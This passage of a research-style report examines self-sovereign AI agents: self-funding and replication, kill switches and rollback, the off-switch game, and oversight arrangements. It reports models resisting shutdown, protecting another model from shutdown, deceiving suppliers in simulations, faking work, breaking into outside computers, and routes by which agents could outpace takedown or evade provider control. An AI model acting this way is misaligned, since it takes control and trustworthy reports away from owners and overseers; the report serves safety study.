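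In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give that name to an agent with all of these abilities. They acknowledge that none exists yet, but argue that one could appear soon because the necessary technologies already exist separately. The paper considers only agents that keep pursuing the goal their developer gave them, such as making money, after the developer has left, so such an agent wouldn't need to want freedom.

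### Four levels of independence

The paper describes four levels on the way to such an agent. Each level above the first takes away one way of stopping it.

| Level | What the agent can do | What no longer stops it | What still can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Long tasks, using a sponsor's accounts, computers and money | – | Ending the program or revoking its credentials |
| 2. Self-funding | Earn and spend enough to cover its costs | Cutting off its funding | Shutting down its computer, or closing the account it runs on |
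| 3. Replicating | Start copies elsewhere and give them its keys, rules and memory | Shutting down any one computer | Removing copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4. Self-sovereign | Test and install changes to its own methods and code | A block that works only against its current methods | Joint action by the companies it depends on |

Suppose the tea shop's customers pay into a wallet that the agent controls, and the agent uses this income to buy tea, hosting and time on a model. At level 2, cancelling the owner's card has no effect, but the owner can still shut the shop by closing the hosting account. At level 3, a copy on another company's computers reopens the shop the next morning, using the memory file with details of the suppliers and regular customers. At level 4, if a payment company learns to recognise these shops and refuses to serve them, the agent looks for another way to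 sell.

Agents don't have to acquire these abilities in order. The shop's agent can already edit its own instructions, which is part of level 4, but it still depends on the owner's card.

### Can an agent cover its costs?

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue, E[R], at least equals its operating cost over some period, such as a week:

E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

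The last term is money wasted on failed attempts. Two figures in the paper make it look easy for an agent to cover its own costs. The AI company MiniMax reports that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour, or 168 dollars a week. A developer reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about 200 dollars within a week, or roughly ten cents a post. An agent with those earnings and that running cost would have about 32 dollars left at the end of the week.

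These figures prove very little. The 32 dollars would still have to cover tools, hosting, fees and failures, and Qu and colleagues note that agent software such as OpenClaw can be very expensive to run. The cost and earnings figures also come from different systems. The only evidence for the earnings is a LinkedIn post by the developer about one week on a platform that could stop paying for machine-written articles.

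An agent can also meet the condition on average and still run out of money. Suppose it starts with 168 dollars, costs 168 dollars a week, and has an even chance each week of earning 400 dollars or nothing. Its expected revenue is 200 dollars a week, but half the time it will be broke after the first week. Conversely, savings can keep an agent running for years without any income.

### Freelance work

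The Remote Labor Index offers better evidence on earnings. It gives agents real projects that clients had commissioned from freelancers, such as floor plans, animations and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5 percent of projects when the index was released. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

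Whether that would support an agent depends on prices and costs. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives an average project price of about 630 dollars and a median of 200. The table estimates each model's income per project attempted by multiplying these prices by its acceptance rate, and compares that income with the most the testers let the model spend.

| Model | Accepted | Income per attempt at the average price | At the median price | Spending limit per project |
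|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $13 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $17 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $32 | $150 |

At the average price, these agents come fairly close to covering their costs. They may do better than the table suggests, because the testers set the limits high enough that most projects wouldn't reach them. But a few large commissions pull up the average price. The agents also didn't have to find clients, and the index excludes work that involves dealing with clients directly. If five out of six clients rejected a freelancer's work, the freelancer would soon struggle to find new ones. Brand and Burnham (2026) caution in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on such self-contained tasks wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job.

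An agent working alone would also have to judge whether its work was good enough to send. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI agent, which accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to model a bathroom in 3D but used an image generator to fake a picture of it. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to catch this, and current agents do that unreliably.

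### Shops run by Claude

Running a business involves the work that the freelance test leaves out. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first version lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling metal cubes below cost. The second version had newer models, better tools and a checklist for pricing new products, and Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weekly losses became rare.

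Claude still depended on people. It could not make payments itself, so it had to check every purchase with a human. People stocked the shelves, delivered orders and helped when things went wrong. It was ready to agree a price for onions months in advance until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. It also offered a staff member a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

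Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to impose some discipline. The new agent approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, so the second was a poor substitute for a human manager.

### A simulated year and 77 real hours

Andon Labs also runs a simulation in which a model starts with 500 dollars and manages a vending machine for a year. Some suppliers cheat or go bankrupt, and customers demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra led the September 2026 table in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average final balance of 15,515 dollars. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about 63,000 dollars. GPT-6 Astra's balance was about a quarter of that.

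Newer models don't always do better. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in the vending-machine test in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model recognised the test and remembered details from the paper describing it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, so it placed only small orders and missed wholesale prices. Its low score may therefore reflect its suspicions more than its business ability.

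Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three models deceived suppliers in the simulation. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Qu and colleagues expect an agent that must earn money to keep running to drift towards illegal work if that pays better, even if its developer meant no harm. These results fit that prediction, though a model that recognises the simulation may treat cheating as part of the game.

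In the most direct test, which used real money, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on November 30, 2026, with 1,000 dollars per business and no human help. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of 89 dollars and no sales. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports that one business, Santa Picked Up, made four sales and lost 177 dollars, while another, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two sales and lost 503 dollars.

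Few human businesses make a profit in their first three days either. The rules also banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required easy refunds, restrictions that an unsupervised agent might ignore. But Andon Labs' platform gave each business advantages that an independent agent would lack, including an American bank account, a debit card, web hosting and a way to take card payments.

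### Copying faster than removal

Level 3 has its own condition, that new copies appear faster than anyone takes them down:

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

Suppose each copy of an agent starts another every 10 days on average. If copies last 12 days on average, each leaves an average of 1.2 successors and their number grows. If they last 8 days, each leaves 0.8, so 100 copies become 80 in the next generation, then 64, then about 51.

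A small group can die out even when the condition holds. If copies appear and disappear at random at the first pair of rates, one copy's descendants have a 10/12, or 83 percent, chance of eventually dying out. For ten copies, the chance that all their descendants die out is 0.83 to the tenth power, or about 16 percent. Removing nine copies is therefore much more useful early on, when there are only ten, than later, when there are a thousand.

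Copying also makes the first condition harder to meet. At a dollar an hour, ten copies cost 1,680 dollars a week to run. If they all write blog posts for the same readers, they may have to share the 200 dollars that one copy used to earn.

The calculation also assumes that each copy fails separately, but copies may all depend on the same company. An agent that uses Claude or GPT can copy its harness, memory and keys to a new computer, but every copy still needs Anthropic or OpenAI to run the model. If the company recognises the agent and cuts it off, all the copies stop at once. An agent can avoid this by running an openly available model on rented computers. It could also buy access through a reseller that accepts cryptocurrency, which makes it harder for the model's maker to identify the customer.

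The developer may also keep control through money. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements: each copy has its own wallet, all the copies share one with the developer, or each copy has its own and pays the developer a share of any surplus. A shared wallet lets the developer stop the copies by withdrawing the funds. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, so early agents like these may be harder for outsiders to stop than for their developers.

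### Can agents copy themselves?

In April 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of four abilities a model would need to copy itself: obtaining resources, getting hold of its weights (the numbers that make up the model), setting up on other computers, and staying there. The institute concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of copying themselves, but could do many of the steps. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

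The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) still considered agents unreliable at key steps in running without human support. It also warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes the results of any test for dangerous abilities less certain.

OpenAI's July 2026 incident is newer but indirect evidence. Its agents broke into computers outside their tests, but they ran on OpenAI's models at OpenAI's expense. Breaking into a computer is also different from setting up a lasting copy there that pays for itself. The incident makes the 2025 results look out of date, but it doesn't show that agents can now do everything copying requires.

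### Truth Terminal and its fortune

Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, is the best-known partial case. In an October 2025 headline, the BBC called it a "crypto millionaire" that was "fighting to become a person". If a model costs a dollar an hour to run, a million dollars would last about 114 years. So an agent that gets rich once may not need a steady income, as long as its money keeps its value. That is doubtful here, because most agents of this type rely on meme coins, cryptocurrencies whose prices depend mainly on jokes and attention.

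Truth Terminal had a wallet but still depended on people. The law doesn't recognise software as a person, so the legal rights to Truth Terminal's fortune stay with the people or organisations behind it. The operator, the host and the social network can also interrupt it through its computer or its social media account. In Qu and colleagues' terms, it is at most a level 2 agent. Another project, Spore.fun, lets agents reproduce and compete with each other, but within an environment that people provide.

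Xu (2026) writes in *The Agent Economy* that every current agent depends on a human who holds its legal identity, bank account or cryptographic keys, and that even a shell company needs human directors or beneficiaries. Xu considers this dependence a limitation to overcome. The paper proposes that agents create their own identities on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single company runs, and use their earnings to bid for computing time. They would use a good record of past work as collateral for loans. Much of this is still a proposal, but it shows that some researchers want to remove the dependence that now gives people control.

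### Would anything prevent it?

One objection is that agents can't make enough money. Qu and colleagues reply that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow field, or only some of the time, and that costs are falling. This is a good answer to the claim that self-funding is impossible, especially since the best freelance score rose about sixfold in less than a year, but it doesn't show that self-funding is near. An independent agent would have to compete with human-owned agents that run on the same models and whose owners can sign contracts, open bank accounts and deal with the police or an angry customer. These rivals would probably move into any easy niche and drive down prices.

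A second objection is that cloud companies, payment firms and governments will shut such agents out. The paper argues that an agent can spread across providers and countries and use a cryptocurrency wallet, so central control "affects prevalence, not existence". That is probably true, but a few agents that move constantly between obscure hosts would be less of a problem than thousands that can rent computers anywhere. Payment systems are also harder to avoid than the paper suggests, because the issuers of many stablecoins can freeze the coins.

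Legal liability might also deter people from launching such agents, but it works only on owners who can be identified, and some people will act anonymously, out of ideology or malice. However, a law can also apply to the hosts, exchanges and model companies that an agent needs, which are easier to find. The paper suggests that the law should allow an agent's funds to be frozen or seized, and should keep some liability for anyone who materially helps to deploy it or benefits from its deployment.

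The paper argues that independence protects a developer's income from account bans and changes in platforms' rules. A developer who wants to make money might therefore want an agent that can keep running after a ban, but has little reason to give up control of it completely. Fully independent agents are more likely to come from people who release them as experiments, a motive the paper compares to the early days of Bitcoin.

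Qu and colleagues answer the last objection, that such agents would be too rare to matter, by pointing to early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which looked marginal at first but had lasting effects. The comparison shows that a few programs can do serious harm if they are hard to remove. It also exposes a gap in the first condition, because botnets don't rent their computers. An agent that used stolen computing power would have a far smaller bill to cover, so its failure to make a profit in a vending-machine test would be weak evidence of how long it could last.

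## What does it take to stop an agent and undo its work?

Owners can still stop their agents because no agent can yet support itself. But an agent may run in several places at once, and pressing "stop" in its app may stop it in only one of them.

Suppose the tea shop's owner finds out at noon on Saturday that the agent has been selling the shop's best tea for five dollars below cost since 8 p.m. on Friday. A complete stop has five parts.

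| Part | What the owner does | What continues if the owner misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the process | Ends the agent's session in the harness | The agent keeps working and may reverse the owner's corrections |
| Revoke credentials | Cancels its logins and keys for the website, email and suppliers | Any program with a copy of a key can still use it |
| Freeze the money | Blocks the agent's card and any wallet or mandate | Repeat orders keep charging the card |
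| Cancel scheduled jobs | Deletes timed tasks from every computer the agent used | A job at 2 a.m. starts the agent again |
| End sub-agents | Shuts down each helper | A helper keeps promising customers the old price |

Revoking the website login also stops forgotten jobs that share it from changing prices, but it doesn't stop a sub-agent with its own email login.

NHIMG, a journal on the security of machine identities, recommends ending the live session first, then revoking access and clearing queued jobs. It warns that an agent may retry or find another route if it loses only part of its access. Many services issue a temporary token along with a right to renew it. To cut off access immediately, the owner has to cancel both, because the agent's software can use the right to renew to request another token, and the current token otherwise works until it expires.

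Okta, which manages logins for companies, describes a "kill switch" for agents that requires administrators to disable three components by hand: the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the server that authorises it. The agent then can't get new tokens, but its existing ones remain valid until they expire or administrators revoke them separately.

### Three stages of damage

The shop sells ten tins of the underpriced tea an hour. At noon the owner ends the session and corrects the price, but a sub-agent that tracks rivals puts the wrong price back a minute later. It takes the owner until 2 p.m. to find the sub-agent and revoke its login. By then, 60 tins have shipped, and the owner cancels the other orders.

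| Stage | Duration | Result | What would reduce the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before detection | 16 hours | 160 tins sold | An alert for prices below cost |
| From detection to a complete stop | 2 hours | 20 more tins sold | A list of every job, login and sub-agent |
| What the owner can't reverse | – | 60 tins shipped, at a loss of 300 dollars | A delay before shipping |

A perfect stop button would have prevented only 20 of the 180 sales. Detection was also the slow step in several real incidents. Anthropic took over two months to discover and report the false tip to the Philadelphia police. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other notes for months before they attacked Hugging Face, according to staff accounts in Fortune (2026). By contrast, PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so only recovery could help.

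OpenAI has since set targets for the first two stages. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that new monitoring of its most capable training runs is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and requires about 20 percent more computing. Staff who receive an alert must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Dangerous activity could therefore continue for about an hour even if both targets are met.

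The monitor also has to detect the danger. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, the monitoring never caught 20 of them and caught only eight every time. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI designed that system knowing what had happened.

### What can the owner undo?

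*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes. Some actions have no outside effect. An action is restorable if the owner can bring back the exact previous state, and compensable if a further step, at a known and limited cost, leads to an acceptable equivalent. An action is hard to recover from if the repair needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort. The rest are irreversible.

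Exact restoration is possible only if someone saved the complete earlier state, the principal can put it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. By these definitions, the shop agent's actions can be classified roughly as follows.

| Action | Class | Best available repair |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file that has a backup | Restorable | Put the saved copy back |
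| Paying a supplier by card | Compensable if the supplier gives refunds on known terms; otherwise hard to recover from | A refund or a dispute |
| Paying from a cryptocurrency wallet | Irreversible unless the recipient cooperates | Ask for the money back |
| Publishing a password | Irreversible | Replace the password, though intruders may already have copied data |
| Sending a message | Irreversible | Send a correction |

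An undo command may reverse an action but not its consequences. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that reverting a file doesn't retract a software release, and that cancelling a tool request doesn't remove data the agent has already copied.

Restoring a backup can also destroy good work. Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to remove an agent's edit to a file after someone else had changed the file. Restoring the whole saved file erased the later change in all eight tests. A more selective method kept the later change in the four tests where the two changes were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, both changes were on the same line, and the method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a similar database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also erased a row added later, even though the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. If the tea shop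 stores orders alongside its prices, restoring Friday's full backup would delete Saturday's orders.

Recovering unsaved text can depend on the browser and the type of text field. Reopening a closed tab restored text from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not Safari. Text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

Waghmare and Sufi also compiled a register of 536 tools that agents can use. It lists 333 as having no outside effect and 115 as irreversible, which is more than half of the rest. These ratings are rough judgements, drafted with AI help and based on each tool's broadest effect. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, also with AI help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the register, and 67 of the others rated the tool's effects as harder to undo than the register had.

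Even reading a web page can be irreversible, because the request for the page can carry private data to an outsider. The researchers examined recordings of agents under attack and could identify the harmful action in 29. A rule that required approval before the agent changed anything would have paused 18 of these. Also requiring approval for web requests to unlisted sites after the agent had read data would have paused all 29, and added only nine prompts across 1,209 harmless sessions. Both rules still required frequent approvals, at about 1.6 prompts per session.

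### The off-switch game

An agent might also resist being stopped. A common argument is that almost any goal gives it a reason to, because it can't finish its task once it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows mathematically how an agent's uncertainty about its goal could remove this incentive.

The agent in their game wants what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It has three options for a proposed action. It can act immediately, bypassing the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by telling the human its plan and waiting. The human then either allows the action, which is worth U to both of them, or switches the agent off.

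If π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, the agent's incentive to defer is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the expected value of deferring, and the second is the expected value of acting or switching off, whichever is higher. A rational human allows the action only when U is positive or zero, so deferring removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones. Δ is therefore never negative, and is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

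Suppose the shop's agent is considering a half-price sale that has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to the owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20. If the agent acts without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. If it defers to an owner who approves every good sale and blocks every bad one, the expected value is 0.6 × 10, or 6. If the owner approves every good sale but catches only a share c of the bad ones, the expected value is 6 − 8 × (1 − c).

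| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act without asking | −2 |
| Switch off | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect overseer | 6 |
| Defer to an overseer who catches 89% of bad actions | About 5.1 |
| Defer to an overseer who catches 13.6% of bad actions | About −0.9 |

The two imperfect catch rates come from Anthropic's experiment with testers and an automated reviewer. Asking the overseer is better for the agent than switching itself off only if the overseer catches more than 25 percent of bad actions. With the weaker overseer, the agent would do best to switch itself off, but asking would still be better than acting alone.

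A more confident agent may choose differently. If the sale has a 90 percent chance of being good, acting yields 7 and deferring to the weaker overseer yields about 7.3. But if that overseer also refuses a fifth of good sales, deferring yields only about 5.5, and the agent has a reason to bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue, for example, that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. They also warn designers against exaggerating an agent's uncertainty, because too much uncertainty makes the agent less useful.

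### Objections to the game

The result requires the agent to have accurate beliefs about what the human might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which an agent has a 10 percent chance of a sign error in its programming that makes it misread the human's preferences. In half of those cases, or 5 percent overall, the agent ignores an order to shut down and causes a loss of 50. The most anyone can gain is 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the human does. A switch that works regardless of the agent's beliefs raises the best expected value to 0.9, unless the agent can find a way around it. The objection is serious because people most need an off switch when something else has already gone wrong.

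The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, an agent has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or new operating system, and only the agent knows which system the code suits. If the agent always asks before running the code, the expected value is 1. Under the best strategy, which yields 1.75, the agent runs old-system code without asking, because the worst result is a harmless failure. If the agent could tell the user everything it knew, it could safely leave the decision to the user. The tea shop's agent usually can't tell its owner everything, because it takes hundreds of actions a day and the owner has only 20 minutes.

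Neth (2025) objects in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an agent might not value learning what people want, or might not learn their actual preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn from that source, and then decide. Their game also has only one round, and the agent loses nothing by asking.

The game shows why an agent designed this way would accept being switched off. Developers did not build the agents now on sale that way, so we need experiments to find out whether they stop when told to.

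### Do models stop when told?

In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it prevented the shutdown and went on to answer more problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises a later paper on the experiment, which covered 13 models. Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over all others lowered its rate to 2 percent.

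A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority, and rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes the results. The team counted even looking at a file before shutting down as a failure, which was a stricter standard than Palisade's.

| What the model was told | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
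| That it might receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| That the shutdown took precedence over all other instructions, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that it would be wiped and replaced | 100% |

Each row represents 1,000 attempts. o3 and o4-mini also complied fully under the two clearest versions. If the models resisted because of a strong drive to survive, they should have resisted most when told they would be wiped, so the results count heavily against that explanation. Palisade's researchers also attribute the resistance largely to a drive to finish the task.

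People still disagree about how worrying that is. A critic commented under the Google DeepMind post that a model which avoids shutdown to finish its work is already reasoning in the dangerous way, and that developers can't write an instruction against every action such reasoning might lead to. One of the researchers replied that obstructing a shutdown to finish one assigned task is much narrower than seeking to survive in general. Thorstad adds that the study involved a single task in which continuing did no significant harm. But for an owner trying to stop an agent, one that resists in order to finish a task can cause as much trouble as one that resists in order to survive.

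Newer tests find much less resistance, but still some. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of agents at work and collected 63,000 responses from seven models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests based on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 percent of those based on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 percent of those based on real programmers' sessions.

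The researchers also ran a smaller test without the signature check, and another in which someone had planted a false request in a file the agent was reading. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results.

| Model | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
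| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

An outsider can easily sabotage an agent that obeys any request to stop, but an agent that is suspicious of such requests may ignore its owner. The signature check seems to help suspicious agents obey their owners, but the planted requests were tested only without it.

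Suspicion doesn't explain every failure, since 61 percent of non-compliant responses in the real programmers' sessions came after the model had confirmed the signature. Some models said that the task came first or was nearly finished. After a warning that its budget was running out, Kimi wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix". Some failures were milder, such as agreeing to stop but choosing the action for postponing. The benchmark tests only replayed recordings, so they show what models would try next but not whether the models could defeat a real stop.

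A separate study found models protecting each other. Fortune (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism after a history of good interactions with it. Google DeepMind researchers had found that such sabotage almost disappeared when prompts didn't stress the importance of the goal. Song, one of the new study's researchers, said its prompts contained no such language. That kind of prompting therefore can't easily explain the result.

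### Emergency stops and rollback in products

These experiments tested whether a model complies when told to stop, but a harness can end the loop even if the model does not comply. Summer Yue had to stop her inbox agent this way after it kept running despite her messages.

Products differ in how precisely they can stop an agent. Staufer and colleagues found that some business platforms only let customers stop all their agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. An operator may hesitate to stop everything if that would interrupt other agents that are answering customers. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, now sells an Agent Kill Switch that can stop one request, one session, one agent or a customer's whole account. It also blocks the agent's credentials, and the company says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

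Fortune (2026) describes how the software company ServiceNow demonstrated its own switch for stopping agents on stage in May 2026. In a simulated attack, a hidden instruction told an agent to set shipping to one dollar and leave the change out of its log. One button revoked the agent's permissions and traced its actions across every system it had touched. The trace helps with repairs because an owner can't reverse a change they don't know about. But ServiceNow had chosen the attack, and an agent that has copied itself or its keys elsewhere would be harder to trace.

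Rollback is less developed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memories, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back. Those 27 include ways to reverse a stored fact, compensate for a half-finished job, or undo an outside effect such as a payment, which is the rarest. Replit's and Railway's recovery tools protect data on those companies' own systems but can't recall an email or a parcel.

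Undoing an agent's changes to itself takes more than restoring its old instructions. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends a tested recovery package that includes earlier settings, tool versions and, where necessary, a snapshot of memory. If the tea shop's owner restores last week's instructions but keeps this week's memory, the agent may still find a note about selling the best tea below cost. The owner could test the package on a copy of the shop by checking what price the agent sets.

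## Which oversight arrangements could keep control in human hands?

A backup or a stop button helps the tea shop's owner only after something has gone wrong. The owner has 20 minutes a day, so most bad actions need to fail without the owner's attention, and the owner needs to see doubtful ones before they take effect. Most proposals for this combine some of five arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it mainly preserves | Main cost | How it typically fails |
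|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions enforced outside the model | Limiting | Some legitimate work stops, and somebody has to write the rules | The rule allows more than the owner meant |
| Agent identities and signed delegation | Seeing and stopping | Other companies have to adopt it, and people lose some privacy | The record names an account but not who decided |
| Separation of duties | Authorising | Delay, and more people or systems | One party ends up in several roles |
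| Automated review with escalation and random checks | Authorising and seeing | A second model, plus attention for the cases it refers | The reviewer and the agent make the same mistake |
| Autonomy that widens with a good record | Authorising | A slow start, and new tests after each change | The record comes from easier conditions |

### Permissions outside the model

Software outside the model can block any request that breaks a rule, just as the shop's card blocks purchases over 50 dollars. Under the principle of least privilege, the rules give the agent no more access than its task needs. PocketOS lost its database because a key for managing web addresses could also delete storage.

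*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) compared written instructions with a program outside the model that hides forbidden tools and checks each request. Three models were given a list of the tools they could use and told not to use any others, but up to 37 percent of attempts to make them use a forbidden tool succeeded. With the program in place, no attempts succeeded. This shows that the program can enforce a list of permitted tools, but not that the list permits the right ones.

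*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports a harder test, with 117 harmful commands written to evade the rules. Without any protection, 98.3 percent succeeded. A layer of fixed rules and approvals reduced this to 30.8 percent, and adding a sandbox reduced it to 7.7 percent. Jing partly simulated the sandbox, but running 66 of the commands against the real one gave a similar rate. In these figures, Jing counted a request for approval as a success for the attacker, assuming that only the agent would answer it.

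The protection also stopped 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11 percent, because the rules and the sandbox allowed the agent to use different folders. Disruption on this scale isn't inevitable, since *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking every tool request just before it ran lowered task performance by at most three percentage points.

Rules can also lose detail when they are converted into software permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system turns this into a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks only that permission, so it will correctly accept a message to anyone. At the tea shop, "refund order 118" could become "may issue refunds" in the same way.

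Zhou and Zhang also note that an agent's choice of plan affects how much access it needs. Suppose the owner asks for a summary of complaints. The agent could read the complaints inbox, or it could send the whole customer database to an outside analysis service. To carry out the second plan, the agent would need every permission it requested, even though the first plan would be enough for the task. The harness should therefore have the agent look for a plan that fits its current permissions, and ask for more only if it can't find one.

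Owners who aren't programmers need a way to write these rules. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model translate an ordinary sentence into a precise rule, which the user then checks. Ordinary software enforces the approved rule, so the agent can't widen it by misreading it later. The paper recommends applying these rules to resources such as folders, accounts and websites, because they are much easier to list than everything an agent might do with them.

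### Identities and delegation

Neither the shop's owner nor its suppliers can easily tell apart agents that share a login. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose identifiers that would distinguish each running agent, link its sub-agents to it, and connect it to a legally responsible person or company. They compare this last link to a licence plate, and note that the person's name needn't be public.

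South and colleagues show how existing login standards could carry this information. The owner signs in with an identity provider, such as the company that runs their email account, and registers the agent there. The owner then signs a delegation token that identifies the owner and the agent, lists what the agent may do, and gives an expiry date or an address where others can check whether the owner has withdrawn the token. A supplier can verify the token before shipping anything.

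The same limits have to hold when the agent starts sub-agents. In *L3M* (2026), a system for agents that extend and improve themselves, an agent can't give a sub-agent permissions it lacks or add to its own. The first agent's descendants together can't spend more than its budget. Mathematical proofs support these guarantees and are stronger evidence than a test, but the guarantees cover only agents that run inside L3M.

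There is little evidence from the wider internet, because identifiers work only if other people recognise them. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026) started a working group on authentication for agents. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) tested a way to trace agents that nobody has registered. A website that keeps receiving odd form submissions could add a distinctive phrase to its page, and AI companies could search their records for the agent that read it. Detection was nearly perfect when the agent's owner wasn't trying to hide.

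Identification also reduces privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked records could show attackers which agents and owners are worth targeting, and that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers. They conclude that some uses of agents shouldn't require identification.

A delegation token proves that the owner gave the agent some authority, but not that the owner knew about a particular order. If the agent acts through the owner's account, the records won't show that an agent was involved.

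### Separating duties

One arrangement bars any agent from proposing, approving and auditing the same change, just as accountants have long kept the person who requests a payment from also approving it. L3M lets an agent edit certain files, but only a human can approve them. The approval applies to the exact text the human read, so any later edit cancels it. *ContextNest* (2026) has a similar rule that nobody can both write and publish a document that agents rely on.

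Jing's system divides the work between a planner, a gate that applies the rules, an executor and an auditor. Across 31 cases, the share of tampering blocked rose from 61 to 90 percent when the executor checked that a file still matched the approved version. The tests also exposed four defects in the system that Jing had not found by reviewing the design.

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) shows how the separation between a change's author and its approver can disappear without anyone breaking the rule. Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London start-up with three engineers, where every code change needed approval from an account other than its author's. Between October 3 and 16, 2026, all 263 changes to the main version, excluding those made by an automatic updating tool, had that approval and had passed the required test. But for 71 of them, or 27 percent, the only approval came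 from an agent using Manji's account. An agent had also helped to make 57 of those 71 changes.

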